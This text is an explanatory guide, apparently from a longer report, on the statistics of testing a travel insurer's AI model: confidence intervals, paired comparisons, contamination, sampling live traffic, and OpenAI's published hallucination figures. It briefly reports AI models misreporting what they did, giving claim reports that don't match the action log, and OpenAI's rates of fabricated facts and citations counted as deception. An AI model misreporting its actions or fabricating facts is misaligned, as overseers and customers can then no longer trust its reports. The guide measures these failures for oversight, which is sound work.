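The insurer runs the private tests on the whole assistant, including its system prompt, document search and claims tool. It records the exact version of the model, the prompt, the policies, the tool definitions, the reasoning setting, the questions and the grading instructions. If anything other than the model changes, the score may change for reasons unrelated to the model.

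Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, also has to match the product. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test. The product might then always get a question right that it normally answers correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it normally answers correctly 40% of the time. A temperature of zero can also make the scores less precise. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the part of the variance that repeated asking can't reduce.

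Before relying on the suite, the insurer should run it twice on the same release and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check. Any clear difference means something in the set-up is changing or the insurer has underestimated the noise.

### How many questions?

If a test has n independent questions and the assistant gets a share p of them wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

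1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With an error rate of 5% and 400 questions, that is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or 2.1 percentage points. Other sizes give these margins, in points:

| Error rate | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The top left figure shows a weakness of the formula, since an error rate of 2% with a margin of 2.7 points gives an interval from below zero to 4.7%. Worse, if an assistant makes no errors in 100 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true error rate were certainly 0%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They conclude that the usual formula is unsuitable for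 tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With no errors in 100 questions, this gives an interval from 0% to 3.7%. With 2 errors, it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

### Ten questions about one page

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same text usually aren't, because a confusing passage can cause an error on every question about it.

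Miller found that the correct standard error (the margin divided by 1.96) on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was about three times as large as the usual formula gave. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

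You can correct for this by subtracting the average score from each question's score, adding up the results within each group of related questions, and squaring each group's total. To get the standard error, you then add up those squares, take the square root, and divide by the total number of questions.

Suppose the insurer had written ten questions on each of 40 policy sections, because it is faster to write several questions about a page that is already open. The assistant gets 20 of the 400 wrong. The usual margin of error is 2.1 points. If four sections have five errors each, the corrected margin is 4.6 points. The nine extra questions per section therefore add much less precision than the usual margin suggests. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that even the corrected margin is too narrow in small tests.

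This is why the insurer writes one question per section. Questions from the same policy document may still be related, but the test includes all 40 documents, so none are chosen at random. An insurer with thousands of individually negotiated policies could test only some of them, and would have to treat the questions from each policy as a group.

### The insurer's results

Here are the invented results for a new release. People graded every response, so the scores need no correction for a judge's errors.

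| Family | Measure | Size | Score | Upper end of 95% interval | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contradicts or adds to the policy | 600 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Documents | Declines or omits a condition | 600 | 8.0% | 10.4% | 12% |
| Nonexistent or unknowable | Gives a specific answer | 300 | 7.0% | 10.5% | 8% |
| Nonexistent or unknowable | Declines the answerable twin | 300 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10% |
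| Citations | Clause missing or unsupportive | 513 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Citations | No citation | 570 | 10.0% | 12.7% | 15% |
| Actions | Report doesn't match the log | 400 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Actions | Possible claim not filed | 200 | 6.0% | 10.2% | 12% |

(The assistant declined 30 of the 600 policy questions and gave no citation in 57 of the other 570 answers, which leaves 513 citations to check. Only 200 of the 400 claims had working tools throughout.)

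The insurer sets its own limits. One way to choose them is to give staff the same questions. If the insurer's phone staff get 4% of the policy questions wrong, a 4% limit means that customers who use the assistant are no worse off. The insurer sets a stricter limit for false reports about claims because they do more harm.

A release passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. *Noisy but Valid* also treats a model as unreliable until the evidence shows that its failure rate is below the limit. This release fails because the assistant may be giving specific answers to as many as 10.5% of the questions that the policies don't settle. Its score of 7% is below the limit of 8%, but the insurer would need about 2,800 questions instead of 300 to show that such a small difference isn't luck. The insurer would do better to change the assistant, for instance by having it pass these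 questions to a person.

### The same questions for both releases

A new release should answer the same questions as the last one, because a passing score doesn't show whether the new release is worse.

Suppose the insurer fixes the problem, ships the assistant, and later tests another version. Errors on the 600 policy questions rise from 12 (2.0%) to 22 (3.7%). If the two versions had answered different questions, the margin of error on this 1.7-point rise would be 1.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance. But both versions answered the same questions, and both got the same 10 wrong. The new version also fails on 12 questions that the old one got right, and gets 2 right that the old one got wrong.

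With b questions that only the new version gets wrong and c that only the old one gets wrong, the difference in error rates is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that gives a margin of 1.2 points, so the true rise is probably between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The comparison is more precise because questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it takes no extra questions.

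The insurer can use the same approach to calculate how many questions it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ, it needs about 7.85 × V/δ² questions, where V is the variance of the difference between the two versions on a single question. In Miller's example, detecting a change of 3 points takes 969 questions. The insurer's two versions disagree on only 2.3% of questions, so V is small. The insurer needs about 450 questions to detect a change of 2 points and about 1,800 to detect a change of 1 point.

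A comparison that finds no clear difference doesn't prove the versions are equally good, because the test may be too small. The insurer can decide in advance how much worse the new version may be, say 1.5 points, and require the upper end of the interval to be below that. If each version got 5 questions wrong that the other got right, the interval would run from −1.0 to 1.0 points, and the new version would pass.

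### Eight tests, eight chances of a false alarm

A comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of signalling a change when nothing has changed. With eight measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) if the comparisons are independent. It is usually lower if the false alarms tend to occur together, and it can't exceed 40%. A team that gets a false alarm on about one release in three will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

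The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of measures. Each of the eight is then tested at the 0.625% level, and 2.73 replaces 1.96 in the margin. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. The margin on the rise in errors from 12 to 22 would grow from 1.21 to 1.69 points, so a rise of 1.67 points would fall just short of it.

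The insurer could instead keep the 5% level, repeat any test that signals a change, with fresh questions for both versions, and act only if the second run signals the same change. If nothing has changed, the second run has only a 2.5% chance of signalling a change in the same direction, so the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.125% per measure, or about 1% for all eight. This requires a reserve of unused questions, but the insurer only has to grade answers to them after an alarm. It can't reuse the original questions, because the two versions would probably differ on them in much the same way.

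Comparing several models creates the same problem. Six models make 15 pairs, each with its own chance of a false result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims about which model ranks higher hold up only if the analysis both pairs results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, a leaderboard for very hard academic questions, ranks one model above another only if their 95% intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, because two models with margins of 3 points each would have to differ by 6 points, although a gap of 4.2 points is enough even without pairing.

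The release limits need a different adjustment. A release has to pass all eight, so adding tests doesn't make it easier for a bad release to get through. An assistant whose true error rate is at any one of the limits has at most about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. But each added test gives a good release another chance to fail. With 600 questions, an assistant with a true error rate of 2% passes the 4% limit about 77% of the time. If all eight measures had that pass rate and were independent, the release would pass all of them only 12% of the time.

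The insurer can fix this with a larger test or a wider gap between the expected score and the limit. With 1,200 questions, the same assistant would pass the 4% limit about 98% of the time, and would pass all eight such measures about 85% of the time. The insurer should do this calculation before it sets its limits, because once a release has failed, there will be pressure to raise the limit instead.

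### Asking the same question again

The tests so far take one answer per question, but a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, tests for this. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary text and image prompts that a model should aim to get right every time, along with slight variations of them. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on 92.4% of the questions. Each of the top twelve models got between 99.3% and 100% right at least once.

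Rojas concludes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong at least once over repeated attempts. The share of its answers that are wrong could be much lower, under 1% if it failed each of those questions once in every ten attempts. A score for being right every time also depends on the number of attempts, so it means little without that number. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has a 90% chance of being right on all of ten attempts, but only a 37% chance on all of a hundred.

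Many errors do recur, though. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports a study by Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University, who gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ten times whether the research supported each one. In 2025, with GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT was 80% accurate and got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times. All the wrong answers came from the other 27.1% of hypotheses, so if the 80% is an average over all the answers, ChatGPT was wrong about three-quarters of the time on those.

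New questions make an estimate of the average error rate more precise than repeated ones do. In an example from Miller, answering every question a second time reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Even unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two-thirds. But repetition requires no new questions, so it still makes sense when specialists have little time to write them. The tester should first average the answers to each question and then calculate the margin of error from those averages, because answers to the same question, like questions about the same page, are not independent.

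Repetition is most useful for questions where a single wrong answer could do serious harm. The insurer picks 50 of these, such as whether a policy covers someone who had a heart attack last year. It words each question four ways and asks each version five times, which makes 1,000 responses. If the assistant gets a question wrong 5% of the time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it, but the chance falls to 18% if the error rate is 1%. If any answer is wrong, the insurer reviews that topic before release.

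For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many of the answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. In one example from TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several models gave 2022 on some days as the year England last won a major football trophy, and on others correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. In another, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

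The assistant's answer to a question can change from one day to the next because of chance, an update to the assistant, or different search results. Asking once a day can't separate these causes. The insurer can ask each of its 50 questions 20 times on one day and 20 times again a week later. If the number of wrong answers to a question rises from two to three, chance is enough to explain the difference, but it isn't enough to explain a rise from none to fifteen.

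### Keeping the questions out of the training data

Public questions can leak into training data, which is one reason to write private ones. Scale AI keeps a private set of Humanity's Last Exam questions to check whether models have overfitted to the public set, meaning they do better on those questions than on similar ones. Private questions can still leak, because an operator that tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer the questions with every run. The operator's contract with the developer should forbid training on them.

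The insurer's own engineers are probably a greater risk than the developer. If they can see the 600 questions, they will adjust the system prompt until the assistant gets those questions right, and the score will no longer reflect its performance on other questions. The engineers should have a separate set of perhaps 200 questions. If the assistant then gets 1% wrong on their set and 4% wrong on the locked 600, they have tuned it to their questions.

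Another defence is to generate new questions for every run, as HalluLens does. No fixed set of questions can then leak, but the insurer can make a paired comparison only if the old model is still available to answer the new questions too. People would also have to check each new set, because mistakes in automatically written reference answers could outnumber the assistant's own errors when its error rate is only 2%.

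Scheduled replacement is a compromise. Google is running a three-week competition to collect new questions for Humanity's First Exam, and LiveBench, another public benchmark, updates its tasks frequently. Google asks for questions that today's models still get wrong, so scores may drop when they are added, even if the models are no worse. The insurer should instead write its replacements the same way as the originals, from sections drawn at random.

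For the insurer, a private set with scheduled replacement is the best choice. If the insurer replaces 150 of its 600 questions every quarter, the whole set is new after a year, and consecutive quarters still share 450 questions. The margin of error on a paired comparison using those 450 is about 15% wider than with all 600. At each replacement, the insurer can also remove questions about policies it no longer sells.

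### One average or a limit on each measure?

Managers will ask for a single number. Suppose the insurer is choosing between the model in its results table and a competitor, and averages the error rates from the four tests:

| Error rate | Current model | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Nonexistent or unknowable | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Citations | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Reports of actions | 1.0% | 6.0% |
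| Average | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The competitor has the better average and does better on three of the four tests, but it gives a false report on 6% of claims, twice the insurer's limit. In an average, good citations can offset a claim that nobody filed, but they don't help a customer who misses a deadline because of it.

Weights can reduce this problem. If reports of actions count ten times as much as each of the others, the current model averages 1.7% and the competitor 4.9%. But the result then depends on the weights chosen, and two departments could each pick weights that favour the model they prefer. Setting limits also takes judgement, though it is easier to debate whether 3% is acceptable for false reports than whether a false report is ten times as bad as a wrong citation.

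Separate limits also have drawbacks. Under a 5% limit, a model at 5.1% fails while one at 4.9% passes, even if the first is much better in every other respect. Limits also don't help the insurer choose between models that pass. The insurer should therefore use the limits to decide which models it could release, and a weighted average to choose among those.

### A version for a small team

Grading the insurer's 1,600 responses takes about 53 hours at two minutes each, and the repeated questions add to that. A small team can start with 100 questions its documents answer, 50 they don't, and 30 tasks for the tool. It can rely on published scores for the public tests.

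| Work | Hours, first time | Hours, each later release |
|---|---|---|
| Write 150 questions, 6 minutes each | 15 | – |
| Check them with a second person, 3 minutes each | 7.5 | – |
| Set up 30 tasks in a copy of the system, 10 minutes each | 5 | – |
| Grade 150 answers, 2 minutes each | 5 | 5 |
| Compare 30 reports with their logs, 3 minutes each | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 34 | 6.5 |

At $50 an hour, that costs $1,700 initially and $325 for each later release. These times and the hourly rate are assumptions. Running the model adds only $9 if each of the 180 responses uses 10,000 tokens at $5 per million. You don't need a statistician either, since *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons, related questions and corrections for multiple tests.

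A suite of this size can catch serious faults. If the assistant gives a false report on 10% of tasks, a set of 30 tasks has a 96% chance of producing at least one. But the suite can't show that an error rate is low, because even with only one error in 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%. The team should therefore set loose limits at first, perhaps 15% for wrong answers from documents, and spend any extra money on more questions for the family that could do the most harm.

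## How do you keep a running number on the errors you care about?

The insurer chose the questions in its suite, but its customers will ask others. They paste in half a letter, get the name of a policy wrong, or ask about avalanches in January and heatstroke in July. To learn how often the assistant is wrong in use, the insurer needs a running number, which is an estimate of one error rate in its own traffic, repeated at fixed intervals by the same method. OpenAI has published figures of this kind for ChatGPT, which show how to produce a running number and how easily its values can stop being comparable over time.

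### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

For the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that came out with the model in August 2025, OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A judge with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported the share of claims with any error and the share of answers with at least one major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results for models that could search the web:

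| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model makes fewer errors only because it writes less. GPT-5's thinking version gave nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3, so shorter answers explain little of its lead. It made about 7.5 claims per answer, and 4.5% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors were probably minor, or several fell in the same answer.

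The card has no figures for ChatGPT prompts with browsing switched off. To compare results with and without browsing, OpenAI used public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. One copy of o3 listed the claims in each answer, and other copies looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. On FActScore's biographies, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 (thinking) got 3.7% of claims wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it. For o3, the rates were 24.2% and 5.7%. With browsing, GPT-5 got at most 1.0% of claims wrong on the public prompts, but 4.5% on prompts like those of real users. The grading may have differed too, but an operator shouldn't assume that its customers' questions are as easy as a benchmark's.

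OpenAI also had people check claims that the judge had extracted. They agreed with its verdict 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The sample they checked probably had more doubtful claims than usual. The judge flagged at most 13% of any model's claims in the table, so if people flagged fewer, the two could disagree on 25% of an ordinary sample only if they hardly ever flagged the same claim. The check also doesn't measure how many claims the judge failed to extract.

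### A break in the series

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same two measures to GPT-5.2. It presents the values in charts, but secondary reports give them as numbers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* lists rates for both claims and answers. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), cites "hallucination rates" of 16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9% for three models without giving a denominator.

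The launch announcement helps to identify these figures. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers had no errors with search and 87.3% had none without it. That leaves 8.8% and 12.7% with errors, which match the secondary reports exactly. The blog's rates must therefore be shares of answers, without browsing. Put together, the December figures for the thinking versions are:

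| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, browsing on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error, browsing on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Answers with a major error, browsing off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5 appears in both tables, but its error rate per claim fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while its rate per answer rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that older models' scores come from their latest versions and may vary slightly, but a small update is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the judge, or the way it splits answers into claims.

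In the December comparison, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5, at 5.8% against 7.3%. A reader who instead compared that 5.8% with the 4.8% published for GPT-5 in August would conclude that the new model was worse.

OpenAI measured GPT-5 by both methods, so the two series can be joined. GPT-5's rate per answer was 4.8% by the August method and 7.3% by the December method. Scaling GPT-5.2's 5.8% by the same ratio gives about 3.8% on the August scale. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the new method changes every model's rate in the same proportion. An operator that changes its judge can avoid this assumption by running the old and new judges side by side, as described earlier.

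OpenAI also used a classifier to pick out prompts on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% on all five.

### From ordinary conversations to flagged ones

OpenAI then switched to a different set of prompts. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no test of factual accuracy among its baseline safety evaluations, but the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, gives results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. On these prompts, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers were 18% less likely to contain any error.

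OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also uses flagged conversations. It reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% "more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that GPT-5.5's answers contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means that 23% fewer claims were false. Taken literally, it would require GPT-5.4 to have been wrong on at least 19% of its claims, since no model can be right more than 100% of the time.

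The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. For example, if an answer makes 10 claims and each has a 10% chance of being false, 65% of answers contain an error. If a new model cuts that chance to 7.7% but makes 12.5 claims per answer, 63% of its answers still contain an error. A customer who relies on the whole answer would hardly notice the improvement.

For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. Astra repeated the flagged error less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer errors overall. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so its December 2025 figures appear to be its last published estimate of how often an ordinary ChatGPT answer contains a major factual error.

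### Two results for GPT-5.5

When GPT-5.5 came out, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. An OpenAI employee replied to such criticism in an online discussion, writing that OpenAI's models had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to 5.4 to 5.5 on an internal test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously caused hallucinations.

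Both can be true, because a model can improve on its predecessors and still guess far more often than a rival. The internal test compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessors, while the 86% looks bad mainly beside a competitor's score.

The 86% hallucination rate also excludes correct answers, as *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* points out, so it can stay the same while errors become rarer. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and got about 37% wrong. An earlier model with the same hallucination rate but 50% correct answers would have got 43% wrong.

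The employee also pointed out that the public test gives no credit for a hedged answer and runs without web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. These objections are reasonable for an operator whose product searches the web, but less so for one whose product doesn't.

"Substantially" fairly describes the drop in false claims but somewhat overstates the drop in answers with errors. If the tests for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 used comparable prompts, the share of false claims fell by about half over the two releases, while the share of answers with an error fell by only about a fifth. Neither the public test nor the internal one shows how often GPT-5.5 is wrong in ordinary use.

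### Why an old model's failures flatter its successor

OpenAI's flagged conversations, like SimpleQA, are a hard set built from earlier models' failures. Such a set is an efficient way to check whether known failures have gone away. To learn how often errors occur, an operator needs a random sample of real use.

The error rate on hard prompts can differ from the rate in live traffic, as the GPT-5.2 card's results on deception show. OpenAI counts made-up facts and citations as deception. In a large sample of live traffic, the deception rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. On prompts like those that had led to deception before, it was 11.8% and 5.4%. The rate on these hard prompts was about 1.5 times the live rate for GPT-5.1 and more than 3 times for GPT-5.2, so no fixed multiplier converts one into the other. The hard prompts also understated the relative improvement between models.

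More often, the bias is in the other direction. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of error on each of 10,000 difficult prompts and a 1% chance on each of 90,000 others. It makes 3,900 errors, a rate of 3.9%, and its developer saves those 3,900 prompts as a hard set. Running the same model on them again would produce about 909 errors, a rate of 23%. Three-quarters of the failures would seem to have been fixed, even though the model hasn't changed, because many of them were bad luck the first time.

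Running the old model again alongside the new one removes this effect, but a hard set built from the old model's failures still favors the new model. Suppose each model fails every time on 40 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts are the same for both. Both models have a 4% error rate, but on a hard set made of the old model's 40 failures, the old model fails on all 40 and the new one on 20. A set built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result.

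A tester can compare two models fairly on a hard set by building the set from a third model's failures, or from equal numbers of failures by each of the two. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from "prior models", without a breakdown by model. If many of them were GPT-5.2's failures, the comparison with GPT-5.4 overstated the newer model's improvement, and the smaller gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may be closer to the real rate of progress.

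### Writing the error down

An operator starts its own running number by defining the error in a sentence that two people would apply in the same way. "The answer contains a hallucination" is too vague, because one rater will count a missing detail and another won't. The insurer uses this definition: "The answer tells the customer something about their cover, claim or deadline that the policy in force or the claims log contradicts or does not support."

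Two claims handlers then apply this sentence to the same 100 answers without conferring. If each marks 5 answers as wrong, and 3 of these are the same, they agree on 96 of the 100. They would agree on about 90 if each had marked 5 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

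Looking at the 7 answers that at least one handler marked is just as useful. The handlers agreed on only 3, so they discuss the other 4 and add a rule for each. One rule might be that an outdated price counts as an error even if the answer links to the current one. They then try the revised sentence on another 100 answers.

The insurer also has to choose a unit for its error rate. It counts answers, because a customer acts on the answer as a whole. Counting claims suits long reports, where a reader can use the good parts and discard the rest. The insurer could also count conversations, since one wrong answer can spoil a whole session. If 4.5% of answers are wrong and a conversation has four answers, about 17% of conversations contain a wrong answer when errors are independent, and fewer when errors cluster in the same conversations.

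Whatever unit the insurer uses, it should sample directly from a full list of those units. If it drew conversations at random and then took one answer from each, answers from long conversations would be under-represented, and those answers may well be the worst.

### Sampling by type of traffic

The insurer sorts a month's answers into three types, counts them all to find each type's share, and draws a random sample from each:

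| Type | Share of traffic | Answers labelled | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy questions | 80% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Questions about medical conditions | 15% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Claims filed through the tool | 5% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

To get the overall rate, it multiplies each error rate by that type's share of traffic and adds the results:

0.80 × 3% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 5% = 4.45%, or about 4.5%.

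Dividing all 23 errors by all 400 answers would give 5.8%. That is too high, because medical questions make up a quarter of the sample but only 15% of the traffic.

With W for a type's share of traffic, p for its error rate and n for the number of answers labelled, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(sum of W² × p(1 − p)/n over all types).

Here that is 2.1 points, so the true rate is probably between 2.3% and 6.6%.

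The insurer fears a false report about a claim more than any other error, so the sample includes 100 answers about claims. Finding 5 errors in those 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Sampling in proportion to traffic (320, 60 and 20 answers) would have included only 20 answers about claims, and one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The overall margin would have been only slightly smaller, at 2.0 points.

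The sample has to cover everything customers see, including conversations they abandoned and those in languages the claims handlers don't read. A computer should draw the sample, because people tend to pick interesting cases. The handlers shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote an answer, or they may grade the new one more leniently.

At two minutes per answer, labelling 400 answers takes about 13 hours a month.

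### How large a change the number can show

Suppose the insurer improves its document search and hopes to see the error rate fall from 4.5% to 3.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, each period needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers in a simple random sample. That comes to about 6,000 answers per period, or 200 hours of labelling. With 400 answers a month, the insurer has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the rate roughly doubles, from 4.5% to about 9.5%.

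A monthly number is therefore a poor way to judge one improvement. The paired test from the previous section needs far fewer answers because both versions get the same questions. The running number is meant to catch problems nobody thought to test for, such as a policy document that someone uploaded in the wrong format.

To avoid reacting to random variation, the insurer can use a control chart, a tool factories have used for about a century. It plots each month's rate around a line at the long-run average, with limits three standard errors above and below. Here the standard error is 1.09 points, so the limits are about 1.2% and 7.7%. The insurer would investigate only if a month's rate fell outside those limits, so a rise from 3.5% to 5.5% would not prompt an investigation.

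If nothing has changed, a point falls outside the limits by chance about once in 370 months. Limits at two standard errors would give a false alarm about every two years. That may be tolerable for one number, but an operator that charts eight numbers would have about four false alarms a year.

Wide limits make the chart slow to show moderate changes. If the true rate rises to 9%, the next month's measured rate has about an 80% chance of crossing the upper limit. If it rises only to 6.5%, the chance is about one in six each month. Many factories therefore also investigate a run of eight points on the same side of the line. If nothing has changed, the chance that any given eight months all fall above it is about 1 in 256.

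The average should come from a stable period, perhaps the first six months. If the insurer keeps recalculating it, a slow rise in the error rate will raise the average too and never trigger an alarm.

### Did the model change, or did the customers?

The running error rate can change even when the assistant hasn't. If medical questions grow from 15% to 25% of traffic and ordinary questions shrink from 80% to 70%, the overall rate rises from 4.45% to 5.35% with no change in the error rate for any type of question. The insurer can report one figure weighted by this month's traffic, which describes what customers experienced, and another weighted by fixed traffic shares, which stays at 4.45% here.

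Fixed weights don't help if the questions within a type get harder. For that, the insurer can store a random sample of prompts and replay them, which means having another version of the assistant answer them. These are invented error rates for two versions on prompts from two months:

| | January prompts | June prompts |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| June version | 3.9% | 5.0% |

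The running number went from 4.5% to 5.0%, so customers saw more errors. On the same prompts, though, the June version makes 0.6 to 0.7 points fewer errors than the January version. The questions became harder, which added 1.1 to 1.2 points. (Differences this small need thousands of prompts to measure, even with pairing.)

OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, mainly to look for disallowed content and deception. It took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model regenerate the final answer, and labelled the results automatically. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports that in earlier research this method could predict whether a rate would rise very significantly. Replay is therefore useful for catching large increases before release, but not for measuring small improvements.

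Replay has its own bias, which OpenAI measured by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the replayed rates sometimes differed significantly from those in production, though they should have matched. An operator can run the same check. If the current assistant is wrong 4.5% of the time in production and 6% when it replays the same conversations, the operator should compare the new version's replay error rate with the 6%.

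Some of the bias comes from replaying only the last answer. The customer's earlier messages were replies to the old version, and the new version might have led to a different conversation. Facts also change, so the reference for a stored question about prices has to include the date the customer asked it.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. The insurer can't file January's claims again, for example. To replay coding sessions with GPT-5.5, OpenAI built a simulator that generates the tools' responses from the state of the code at the time. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose correctly only 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The insurer could replay its claims in the copy of its claims system that it already uses for testing.

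### Privacy

Sampling real traffic means people read what customers wrote. A travel insurer's customers write about heart attacks and pregnancies, and British law gives health data extra protection. The insurer should tell customers about the sampling, remove names and contact details before anyone labels an answer, and limit who can see the text. It can delete the text after perhaps 90 days and keep only the date, type and label, which are enough to calculate the running number. The replay set has to include the text, so the insurer should keep the set small and replace it on a schedule.

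Removing identifying details can distort the labels. In its replay test, OpenAI saw an apparent increase in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5, but suspected that removing these details had caused false alarms. This could happen if a program deleted a policy number from the customer's message but left it in the assistant's answer, so that the assistant seemed to have invented it. Replacing each detail with the same realistic substitute throughout a conversation avoids this problem. Dates and amounts have to stay accurate, since the label may depend on them.

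The sample will not include customers who refuse to let the insurer use their conversations. If many of them ask about medical conditions, the share of medical questions should still come from a count of all traffic, but the error rate on those questions will come only from customers who agreed.

### Why complaints undercount

Many operators already count complaints, which takes less work than labelling but misses every error that customers don't notice or don't report. If 450 of 10,000 answers are wrong, customers notice one in five of those errors, and one in ten of the customers who notice complain, the insurer receives 9 complaints. That is a complaint rate of 0.09%, compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

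The trend in complaints is no more reliable than the level. If a new "report a problem" button doubles the share of customers who complain, the count goes from 9 to 18 with no change in the assistant. If errors become more plausible and customers notice only one in ten, complaints halve. Customers usually ask what their policy covers because they don't know, so they have trouble spotting a wrong answer. Some will also complain about correct answers they don't like.

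OpenAI's flagged conversations have the same limitation, since they contain only the kinds of error that users can spot.

Complaints are still a good way to discover new kinds of error. The insurer should check each one, add the confirmed errors to a hard set that it keeps apart from the random sample, and test every release on that set.

### Who does the counting

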